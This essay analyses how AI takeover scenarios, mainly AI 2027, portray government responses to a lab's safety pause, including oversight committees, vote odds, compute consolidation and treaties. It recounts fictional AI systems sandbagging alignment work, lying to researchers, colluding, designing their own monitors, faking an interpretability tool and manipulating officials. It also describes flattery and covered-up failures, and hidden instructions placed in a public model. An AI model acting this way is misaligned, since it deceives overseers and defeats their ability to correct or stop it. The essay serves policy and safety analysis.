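# How AI takeover scenarios depict governments responding to a lab's safety pause

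## What a safety pause is, and the ways a government can respond to one

A safety pause is a company's decision to stop training, releasing or internally using an AI system because of evidence that it is unsafe. Several published stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people can no longer take back, center on such a decision. Researchers at a leading company find signs that their best system is working against them while a rival is close behind, and someone must choose whether to stop. Government officials enter the stories at about this point because the choice affects national security as well as the company's business, and their responses differ widely. In one story a president orders the system's termination, and in another officials sit on the committee that votes to keep using it. The government is usually that of the United States, and the rival is usually China.

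### The case of Agent-4

The best-known example is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). A scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of a possible future, written to show how one event could lead to another. *AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, through 2027. By September, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human, with 300,000 copies of it working inside the company.

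An older system, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 and finds two kinds of anomaly. First, copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks (research into keeping AI systems to their developers' aims) when random noise is added to them. Noise normally makes a system perform worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been trying to do the work badly and that the noise interfered. Second, interpretability probes, which look for signs of particular topics in a system's internal activity, show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work.

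OpenBrain's alignment researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team wants to put Agent-4 "on ice", run more tests, and bring back Agent-3 to help design a more transparent replacement. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. OpenBrain has not paused anything by the time the memo reaches the press and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers then ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The committee's vote is the story's branch point, the decision at which a scenario splits into different endings.

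In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned, which means that its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Agent-3 is misaligned too, but more mildly. It flatters its users and covers up failures, but it does not plot, whereas Agent-4 deliberately works against the company, OpenBrain. *AI 2027* tells readers this, but the people at OpenBrain cannot read a system's goals directly, and their probes are prone to false alarms. The officials therefore have to decide on evidence that a system that was not working against the company might also have produced.

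DeepCent's position matters because a pause would let it cut into OpenBrain's two-month lead. A lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival a company or country is, measured in months of progress. By September, Agent-4's labour gives OpenBrain about a year's worth of algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) every week, so systems a few weeks apart can be very different. How quickly a pause would use up the lead also depends on DeepCent's speed. In August of the story, AI multiplies the pace of research by 25 at OpenBrain and by 10 at DeepCent. At that rate, DeepCent would need more than two months to make the progress OpenBrain made in its last two.

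### Training, internal use and release

A company can pause training, internal use, or public release. Pausing training means that it builds no stronger system. Pausing internal use means that it withdraws an existing system from its own staff and projects, and pausing public release means that it keeps the system from customers.

The Oversight Committee's decision is about internal use. OpenBrain has not put Agent-4 on sale, but the system does the company's research, handles its cybersecurity and is designing its own successor. A promise to hold back Agent-4's release would therefore have been a small sacrifice for the company and left the danger unchanged. Rules that apply only at release don't cover a case like this. In the story, OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counted only external deployment, so the British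 government is told nothing. Training is harder to separate from internal use, because OpenBrain trains its systems almost continuously while it uses them.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also concerns internal use. This scenario from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, reworks that story with three American companies nearly tied for the lead. *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (2026), a fictional news article on the forum LessWrong, concerns training. In it, a fictional version of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stops the large training runs that produce new models but keeps selling existing ones. That pause would not affect a dangerous system already in use inside the company.

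The plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, applies to whole countries. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, from 2030 to 2040. Semafor called the plan a temporary pause of frontier AI research. The summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, instead describes a narrower ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI systems. Much AI work would continue under the narrower ban.

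Real pauses differ in the same way. In 2026 Anthropic stopped some of its training after hacks by rogue agents (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), while the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models (covered by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #173*).

### Five responses

Officials who learn that a lab may pause can support continuing instead, by voting for it, encouraging the company to keep going, or rejecting offers that would make stopping easier. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, and the president later declines a treaty with China that would have paused AI development in both countries.

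A government can take joint control, which gives it a formal share in the company's decisions. The White House in *AI 2027* does this by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee.

A government can back a slowdown by supporting a company that works more slowly or falls back on a weaker system, and it may also protect that company from the consequences. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to move the computing power of five trailing companies to OpenBrain. Such a transfer is called compute consolidation. In *AI 2040*, governments agree to slow the whole field so that no company has to bear the consequences alone.

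A government can order a halt without the company's consent. In the 2026 scenario, the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4. But halting one system need not slow the country's AI development. The same president soon moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor to overtake China.

Finally, officials can leave the decision to the company. In the fictional Anthropic article, the company's board approves the pause together with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members own no company shares. Legislators plan hearings and foreign governments call for talks, but the US government neither orders nor forbids the pause.

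Joint control differs from the other four responses because a committee still has to decide whether to continue or slow down, whereas a president who issues an order has already decided. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the same committee considers the same evidence and votes six to four, but it chooses to continue in one and to slow down in the other. A reader who knows that a government has joined such a committee therefore knows who will decide, but very little about what they will choose.

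Siding with continuation also differs from forced resumption, in which a government compels a company to restart work it stopped for safety reasons. A government that refuses to support a pause can decline to negotiate with the rival, refuse to restrain domestic competitors, or warn publicly that the country will lose. Any of these makes a pause harder to sustain but leaves the company free to stop. Forced resumption requires legal or practical control over a company that wants to stay stopped, and perhaps over the staff who would do the work. The vote to continue in *AI 2027* is not an example, because OpenBrain had not stopped any work that officials could make it restart. None of the narratives below has a forced resumption at its branch point.

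| Narrative | Author and date | What the pause covers | Who decides | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Nothing; internal use of Agent-4 continues | Oversight Committee, 6–4 | Takes joint control, then sides with continuation |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Internal use of Agent-4, restricted at first and later ended | Oversight Committee, 6–4 | Takes joint control, then backs a slowdown and consolidates compute |
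| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Internal use of Agent-4 | The president, after government-run tests | Orders a halt |
| *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* | A LessWrong contributor, April 2026 | Training of new models | The company's board and trust | Leaves the choice to the company; five other governments call for negotiations |
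| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Development of superintelligence in both countries | The American and Chinese governments | Backs a slowdown by agreement with China |

### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A forecast assigns a probability to a claim, such as a 30 per cent chance that a government will halt a training run by some date, while a scenario follows one course of events. *AI 2027* has elements of both, since it states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" but also that it depicts one of many possible futures.

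Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the date by which he thought it as likely as not, had moved to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published, though the year in the title remained his single most likely one. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained this in *Introducing AI 2027*. Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly one chance in five that events move at least that quickly.

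Eli Lifland, another co-author, described the method in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. On the large questions, in which he included government involvement, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. The details were less certain, and he recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. By the same standard, *AI 2027* presents close involvement by Washington as likely, and the ten-member committee with its six-to-four vote as one of many ways that could happen.

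A reader who finds each step of a story convincing can easily become far too sure of its ending, because every step has to happen for the story to come true. The probability of the whole story is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

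An author who includes only the most likely event at each step makes the opposite mistake. Lifland gave the example of some extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. This author would leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent, so a story without one is less likely than a story with one. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events.

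The narratives were also written to answer different questions, which limits what each can show about governments. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the same branch point and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely have left humans in control. Presenting the two endings together does not imply that they are equally likely. The 2026 scenario assumes that the American government reacts "somewhat more competently" than in *AI 2027*, so the president's order partly reflects its author's starting assumptions. *AI 2040* is, in its authors' words, "a recommendation, not a prediction", and *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. It can show what a coordinated slowdown might involve, but it is poor evidence that governments would agree to one.

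In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of *AI 2027*, recounts calling the scenario "a work of fiction" when it appeared and again after its dates slipped. The slippage counts against anyone who took 2027 as a firm date, but it is weaker evidence about how officials would behave at the branch point, whenever that came. AI Futures Project argues that many of the same dynamics would play out in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves once it automates its own research than on the year in which that begins. This is a reasonable reply on timing, but it doesn't address the scenario's political assumptions. Officials would still have to hear of the danger, believe it, and weigh it against the fear of losing to China, and they could act only with whatever legal powers they had.

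## AI 2027's joint committee and its vote to continue

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain already has close ties to the US government when its researchers begin to suspect Agent-4. The Department of Defense starts expanding its contracts with the company in late 2026, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In February 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. OpenBrain's leaders want to stay on good terms with the executive branch because it is almost the only body that could stop them. Eli Lifland said on AXRP that a company in this position would not want officials to find out later that it had been hiding very capable systems.

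The officials are most interested in hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone raises the possibility of nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, argue against it. He settles for adding security requirements to the company's defence contract.

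Chinese spies steal Agent-2 anyway. In response, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and in May the contract starts requiring security clearances for everyone working on the company's models. The clearance process pushes out some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety and might therefore become whistleblowers. In July, the trailing American companies lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because the president is already on its side.

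### The contingency plans of August 2027

By August, AI systems clearly do most of OpenBrain's research, and officials start to plan for possibilities they had treated as hypothetical, such as AI undermining nuclear deterrence or a six-month lead in cyberwarfare leaving an opponent defenceless. The president asks whether the systems are really on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient.

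The White House knows that the public dislikes AI, but believes that the country will lose catastrophically to China if it stops developing the technology. It offers voters job training and unemployment insurance, but focuses mainly on the race. It tightens chip export controls, orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further, and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy.

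Two of the government's contingency plans are for a threat to America's lead. In one, it would use the Defense Production Act to take the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, five times the 10 per cent held by its Chinese rival, DeepCent. *AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that the seizure would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted, though officials might win them over by bringing them into the project. The other plan, which the White House regards as a last resort, is a military attack on Chinese data centres.

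A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI system goes rogue. They think this is unlikely, and their main worry is still a foreign rival, because the intelligence agencies fear that a rogue system might escape and ally itself with an adversary for protection. AI 2027 compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and returned to destroy it with an army drawn mainly from rival native cities. Nobody knows how to prevent such an alliance, but officials and OpenBrain agree to have a system for emergency shutdowns of data centres where anyone detects suspicious activity.

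The shutdown system works best in a crisis that everyone can recognise. Agent-4 never causes one, because it has no reason to escape while OpenBrain trusts it to design its successor. The signs that researchers notice in September are much more ambiguous. Someone would have to decide that they justified shutting down the company's most valuable system, and in the race ending nobody does.

Diplomats consider whether a treaty with China could commit both countries to halt research if someone found evidence of a rogue system, and how each could check that the other had stopped. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nuclear arms control offers a starting point. But officials would rather extend America's lead than negotiate. China has more to gain from a treaty and makes overtures to American diplomats, but these lead nowhere. Two months later, opponents of a slowdown tell the Oversight Committee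 that a treaty is unlikely, which is true partly because the administration has not tried to get one.

### From the leaked memo to the committee

The alignment researchers' memo about Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain until October, when a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. In Lifland's retelling on AXRP, the company had by then decided to carry on, and the whistleblower had quit. The public first learns of Agent-4 from the resulting article, headlined "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Besides the signs of misalignment, the article reports that Agent-4 could help make biological weapons, is unusually persuasive and could automate most office jobs.

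The tech industry and the intelligence agencies argue that America is in an arms race and must win. Congress is unconvinced and subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, now call stopping AI their top priority, though some are worried about jobs and others about misalignment or weapons. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue system and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

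Most of the pressure to stop comes from people who have no direct control over OpenBrain. A subpoena can force an executive to testify, but it can't force the company to shut down an AI system. The White House, which has the contract with OpenBrain, tightens its control over the company because it worries that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that OpenBrain may have become too powerful, with aims that differ from those of the United States, and about ordinary political problems such as job losses.

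Fears about a private company's power, job losses and misalignment are all reasons for more government control, but they aren't all reasons to stop Agent-4. An official who mainly fears the company's power gets much of what they want once the government shares in its decisions, and may then prefer to keep a powerful system running under joint management. Someone worried about jobs gains little from an immediate halt, because OpenBrain has not put Agent-4 on sale. Only the fear of misalignment bears directly on whether OpenBrain should keep using the system internally. A government could therefore take a much larger role in a lab for reasons that have little to do with the danger the lab's own researchers have reported.

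The government creates the committee without a new law, by amending its 2026 agreement with OpenBrain. The agreement is an OTA, a flexible contract that federal agencies can use outside the normal procurement rules. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense employee protests. It then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established the oversight it needed. After that, the administration's own reputation depends partly on the arrangement.

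Several government employees sit on the committee alongside the company's leaders. *AI 2027* does not say how many there are, which agencies they come from or who chose them, and it mentions no legislators, independent scientists or foreign officials. In a podcast interview from the legal publication Lawfare, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo describes the committee as a mixture of chief executives and government, "the president in particular". That matches the larger committee that appears later in the slowdown ending, but the story does not place the president on the committee at the time of the vote.

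The same interview suggests that this picture of government drew on about 30 tabletop exercises the team had run, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems in a crisis. Some of those who played the US government had worked in government. Frazier and colleagues do not discuss how often the players set up a joint committee or how they responded to warnings like those about Agent-4. The exercises therefore lend some support to the idea that officials would get involved, but much weaker support to the idea that a committee would take a formal vote.

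### The two cases and the chief executive's compromise

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project now depends on Agent-4. They say there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if Agent-4 is misaligned and OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Their evidence includes anomalies in Agent-4 itself and experiments on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. The experiments show fairly clearly that OpenBrain's training would not fix a system that was working against the company and that its tests would not detect one, though they do not show that Agent-4 is such a system.

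Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive because red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, gives false alarms, as do the probes. They are confident that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 watches it inside secure data centres. They also argue that slowing down would give up America's two-month lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

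The evidence is indeed inconclusive, since nobody has shown that Agent-4 is either dangerous or safe. This supports continuing only if the burden of proof lies with those who want to stop. OpenBrain has placed it there since at least April, when it generally expected anyone who doubted its alignment methods to prove their case. The committee appears to follow the same rule. If it had instead required proof of safety before internal use could continue, the same evidence would have favoured a halt.

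The reassurance about monitoring is weaker than it sounds. Copies of Agent-3 read every line of Agent-4's code, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are. According to a footnote, if OpenBrain uses 1 per cent of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitoring system needs a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4, it can check one in ten (0.01 ÷ 0.1) of the processing steps by which Agent-4 produces its output. The data centres are also secure partly because copies of Agent-4 watch the network for intruders, so a committee member who relied on these safeguards would be relying partly on the system under suspicion.

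The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. This would appeal to a hesitant member, who could respond to the warning without giving up the lead. But the model-organism experiments had already cast doubt on this remedy, because they suggested that a misaligned system could keep its goals through further training.

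### How a 6–4 vote could have gone the other way

The committee votes six to four to continue internal use of Agent-4, so it has ten members if nobody abstained. If one member of the majority had changed sides, the vote would have tied, and AI 2027 gives no rule for breaking a tie. If two had changed sides, the committee would have voted six to four to slow down, as it does in the story's other ending.

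AI 2027 does not report how each member voted, so the 6–4 total does not show what the officials wanted. If the committee had four officials and six company leaders, the leaders could have won the vote with every official against them. Four officials who all wanted to slow down would have needed two company leaders to join them. With five of each, at least one official must have voted to continue, and with six officials, at least two must have.

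A simple calculation shows how much the vote can depend on who is appointed. Suppose that, after hearing both cases, each of the ten members has a 60 per cent chance of voting to continue, and that they decide independently. The chance of at least six votes to continue is the sum of C(10,k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 10, where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of ten, which comes to about 63 per cent. The table compares that committee with one whose members have all seen stronger evidence of danger, and with one where two of the ten appointees are certain to vote for a slowdown.

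| Committee | Majority to continue | Tie | Majority to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten members has a 60% chance of voting to continue | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| Stronger evidence lowers every member's chance to 50% | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| Two members are certain to vote to slow down; the other eight stay at 60% | 32% | 28% | 41% |

*Percentages are rounded, so rows may not add up to exactly 100.*

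With these numbers, filling two seats differently changes the outcome slightly more than evidence that shifts each of the ten members' voting probability by ten percentage points. The 60 per cent is illustrative, and real members would not decide independently, because they would hear one another argue and a compromise like the chief executive's could sway several at once. Still, the example shows how one committee could plausibly reach either decision on the same evidence, as it does in the two endings of *AI 2027*.

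If the chief executive voted for his own compromise, and a replacement would have voted to slow down, replacing him would have produced a tie. The employees who protested the White House's plan to replace him were defending their boss, but they may also have saved a vote for continuing. The White House might instead have picked someone more eager to race than he was. It wanted a person it could trust, and AI 2027 gives no sign that it was looking for someone more worried about Agent-4.

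### What follows the decision to continue

OpenBrain officially says it is adding safety measures to make its AI more capable and more trustworthy. In practice, it edits the Spec, the document describing how its systems should behave, and does a little retraining with a new technique. The warning signs go away and the company's leaders are easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk, but Agent-4 is still misaligned and is now more careful.

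The disappearance of the warning signs should not have reassured the committee much. The probes were equally likely to stop detecting them whether the retraining had given Agent-4 the right goals or taught it to hide the wrong ones, so the result gave no reason to favour either explanation. The company had no reliable test to distinguish an honest system from a deceptive one. The quick fixes left the committee worse informed than before the vote, because they removed the only evidence that had caused it to meet.

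The safety team keeps looking for ways to expose misalignment, but it is outmatched. The secret project has about ten human alignment researchers, while 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at 60 times human speed. Many copies of Agent-3 help the researchers, but cannot be trusted to tell a real solution from one that only looks good. Weaker systems flag some of Agent-4's statements as lies. When the researchers ask Agent-4 to explain itself, it claims that its work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing answers. The team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores. AI 2027 describes no condition that would make the committee vote again.

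Agent-4's main task is to design Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 builds it around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. After some debate about alignment and control, the company starts using Agent-5 internally in November, with older systems still monitoring it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring but is far too weak for the task, while Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system.

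From here on, Agent-5 can shape what the Oversight Committee knows. It understands which evidence would make the members stop the project, and ensures that none appears. It also supplies evidence that will make them trust it, such as results from a fake interpretability tool. The tool is accurate in every test case but reports harmless thoughts when used on Agent-5, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

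The committee still has the formal power to order OpenBrain to stop using Agent-5, and the humans could probably still shut it down. But Agent-5 can influence all of the committee's sources of information, so the committee sees no reason to act. Its members have already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has visibly happened since. Agent-5 shows them prototypes of what it could do with more freedom, including better power plants, profitable products, lobbying on OpenBrain's behalf and untraceable cyberattacks on China. The members are jubilant, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all of these areas.

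AI 2027 argues that the political part of its story does not depend on superhuman persuasion. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, and events could unfold as written even if it were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believed that OpenBrain's systems were safe and wanted to go on believing it. That seems a fair defence of the politics, but it does not cover the fake interpretability tool, which has to deceive experts who are actively testing it. If researchers outside Agent-5's control could have exposed the tool, the committee might have had the evidence it needed to stop, whatever its members wanted to believe.

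### The president turns down a pause treaty

In November, DeepCent is three months behind and China badly wants both countries to slow down. China's General Secretary understands that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with their arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans favour negotiating.

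OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them, and the race goes on.

A month earlier, opponents of a slowdown had argued that it would sacrifice a lead of only two months. A treaty would have met that objection, since DeepCent would have had to pause too. Now the lead is longer, and its length has become the reason to refuse. The two arguments leave hardly any situation in which the United States would stop, because stopping seems too risky when the lead is small and unnecessary when it is larger. The president might still have doubted that China would keep its word, but he does not raise this concern in AI 2027.

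The president's refusal is also better evidence of the government's position than the committee's vote, since the six votes to continue could, in principle, all have come from company leaders. He refuses on the advice of the company that the committee was set up to oversee, and AI 2027 records no separate advice from the committee's government officials.

By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. *AI 2027* describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control of their future. In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. OpenBrain releases it to the public after a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, shows that it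 would refuse malicious requests. A footnote adds that this safety case is true. It does not resolve the question the alignment researchers had asked, however, because a system can refuse to help terrorists and still have goals of its own.

Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's system persuades Beijing of the same about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones in which AI systems direct the construction of factories and robots. In 2029 they make peace and agree to replace both countries' systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone. But the two AI systems proposed the deal and helped design Consensus-1, which serves their goals instead. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons. Humans had wanted the treaty that the president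 rejected in 2027 and could still have checked compliance with it then, but by 2029 they can only ratify what their AI systems have worked out.

### Joining the company without compelling it

The vote settles an argument inside OpenBrain between worried researchers and most of the company's leaders, who end up wanting to continue. Officials therefore do not have to compel anyone.

The government can put pressure on the company. It is a major customer, has its own people on the security team, and has considered removing the chief executive. Even so, if the company's leaders had all wanted a halt, the outcome would have depended on how the committee's seats were divided, which AI 2027 does not specify. On a ten-member committee, six officials could have outvoted the company's leaders, but with only four or five, the White House would have needed some other kind of authority.

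The government would also have needed people to carry out the order, and the employees had already made the White House back down once, over the chief executive. But their cooperation matters less in AI 2027 than it would at a present-day company. In June, OpenBrain's research would have slowed by half without its human researchers, and by September they can barely follow what the AI systems are doing. As long as Agent-4 is running, the project needs few willing humans. A staff walkout would have been a much greater obstacle if the government were trying to restart a system the company had already switched off.

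## Endings in which officials slow the project or order a shutdown

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee hears the same arguments about Agent-4 as in the ending where it votes to continue, but votes six to four to slow down and reassess. Its reasons are immense public pressure and the members' own fears that the system is misaligned. Both are also present before the vote to continue, so the endings differ only because a couple of members give them more weight. New evidence about Agent-4 comes only after the vote, because the slowdown makes it possible to collect.

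### Restriction first, shutdown later

OpenBrain does not switch Agent-4 off at once, because the people who want to race are still powerful. It first locks the memory bank that the copies share. Half a million copies had been exchanging thoughts in a form people could not read, and now they have to write to one another in English on Slack. Individual copies may still be misaligned, but they can no longer coordinate easily.

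The lock also exposes the many lies Agent-4 has told about its research, because copies that cannot agree on a story in private have to invent new lies to protect the old ones. The alignment team searches for these lies with weaker models, which are fast enough to read every message, and uses what it finds to train a lie detector. OpenBrain's earlier lie detectors gave so many false alarms that AI companies had ignored them.

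OpenBrain also vets several dozen leading outside alignment researchers and brings them into the secret project, which had about ten of its own. This gives the project five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely. The enlarged team isolates saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each the same questions about its earlier work. The copies all give the simplest excuse, that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. But the questioners are experts in those techniques and keep asking for details, and the copies contradict one another.

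The team eventually discovers that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to read the internal workings of AI systems. It had hidden this because it wanted to use the knowledge to make its successor pursue Agent-4's goals instead of those in the Spec. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and brings back older models such as Agent-3.

According to a footnote, this evidence was enough for OpenBrain's leaders and would have been "far more than enough" for most people. The committee had already voted to slow down, and officials had won a proper investigation, but the system stayed on until the company's leaders were convinced. The leaders therefore seem to have kept something close to a veto over the shutdown.

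Like the compromise that the chief executive proposes before the vote, the restriction leaves Agent-4 running under closer watch. Under the compromise, OpenBrain retrains the system until the warning signs disappear, so people can find out less about it. The restriction makes such signs easier to see, because it stops the copies from agreeing on what to hide.

The slowdown is still a gamble because Agent-4 keeps working while under investigation. OpenBrain even uses it to help train its replacement, Safer-1, since research now moves so fast that unaided humans could hardly keep up. Agent-4 had wanted to design its own successor all along. The team believes it can control the risk. As precautions, it builds Safer-1 from the older Agent-2 and removes the internal memory that had let Agent-4 reason without words.

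### What the slowdown costs

Safer-1 reasons in English and is not rewarded in training for making that reasoning look good, so people can usually tell what it is thinking by reading it. It is still misaligned, because most of its training is unchanged. But it cannot plot much without someone noticing, and the researchers can see exactly how its goals have gone wrong.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 could make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 70 times as fast as it would be without AI, while Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast. In four weeks, OpenBrain would therefore make 80 weeks of ordinary progress with Safer-1 instead of 280 with Agent-4, a loss of about 200 weeks, or nearly four years. The real loss would be smaller if the easiest discoveries ran out quickly, as *AI 2027* predicts they will at some point.

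OpenBrain spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September. By December DeepCent's systems are about as capable as OpenBrain's, and America has lost its lead, as opponents of a slowdown had warned the committee it would.

The project soon regains the lost ground. Hundreds of alignment researchers join over the winter and use Safer-1 to try out many training methods, reading its thoughts each time to see which goals took hold. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned, still readable, and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Replacing the dangerous system with an equally capable safe one has taken roughly three months, a very short time for a problem no one had solved before. Most of the ending's optimism lies in this step. If the work had taken two years, the committee would have had to choose between safety and the lead repeatedly, each time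 from a weaker position.

### Buying back the lead with other companies' computers

The president responds to the lost lead by consolidating computing power. In November he negotiates with the leaders of the other American AI companies, who want to keep their power and rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They agree to a kind of soft nationalisation in return for concessions, including places in the project. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five leading rivals' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

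OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. American companies hold about 70 per cent, but the remaining 20 points are in small clusters, needed for essential work, or too hard to gather and secure.

AI systems now do all the research on both sides, and a shortage of computing power for experiments limits their progress. Extra computing power is therefore a better substitute for a lead in ideas than it was when brilliant researchers could get more out of fewer chips. By February 2028, OpenBrain's advantage in computing power has helped its newest system, Safer-3, multiply the pace of research by 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. Part of the gap comes from American cyberattacks, which are slowing China's progress by 40 per cent.

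The White House had drawn up the consolidation plan in August as a way to race harder. In this ending, the plan makes a slowdown feasible. Without it, OpenBrain would have given up its lead with no obvious way to recover it, and another American company might have overtaken it while it rebuilt. The ending therefore depicts a rather special case, a slowdown by a country whose companies hold a large reserve of computing power and are willing to part with it.

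*AI 2027* relies heavily on the rival chief executives' willingness to cooperate. They do not sue, and they accept token payments instead of holding out for astronomical sums. They might do so because their own projects are behind, and a seat inside the winning project may be worth more to them than a company that no longer matters. Yet these companies had lobbied in July to slow OpenBrain down, and four months later they hand it most of their computers, just after learning that OpenBrain's best system was working against OpenBrain. The story does not mention resistance from their shareholders, boards or staff. Their consent also lets the story avoid the legal question of whether the president could have forced the transfer.

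### The committee's growing power

Under the same deal, the body that supervised one company comes to control most of the country's advanced AI. The rival chief executives and various officials share power in it, under the president. Some members begin to fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could secretly alter the Spec so that the AI systems obeyed that group while appearing to serve everybody.

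Nobody tries this, partly because some members have scruples and partly because the others fear that their allies or the AI systems would betray them. The safety measures also help, because OpenBrain chose a design that lets people read the AI's thoughts and catch it scheming. The same design makes it harder for executives to plant hidden loyalties in the AI without being caught.

The committee then writes rules for itself. It now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, and the full committee must approve any change to the Spec. The AI systems put the committee's formal orders above those of any individual leader, and every member can read the records of the other members' conversations with the AI systems. These rules protect the members from one another but give Congress, the courts and the public no new power over the committee.

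In the 2028 election, Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the president and several of his allies sit on the committee that controls it. Some members want the government to use it to learn which policies people want. Others reply that the opposition would need the same help. The committee settles on equal access for both major parties, out of idealism and because someone might otherwise tell the press. When voters at public meetings ask the vice president, now a candidate, who controls the AI systems, he refers vaguely to a group of national security experts. His opponent wants Congress to take control. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily.

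In May the president releases a smaller version of the latest system, Safer-4, to the public, with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. So the committee keeps the election mostly fair while using its systems to shape opinion on the issue voters care about most.

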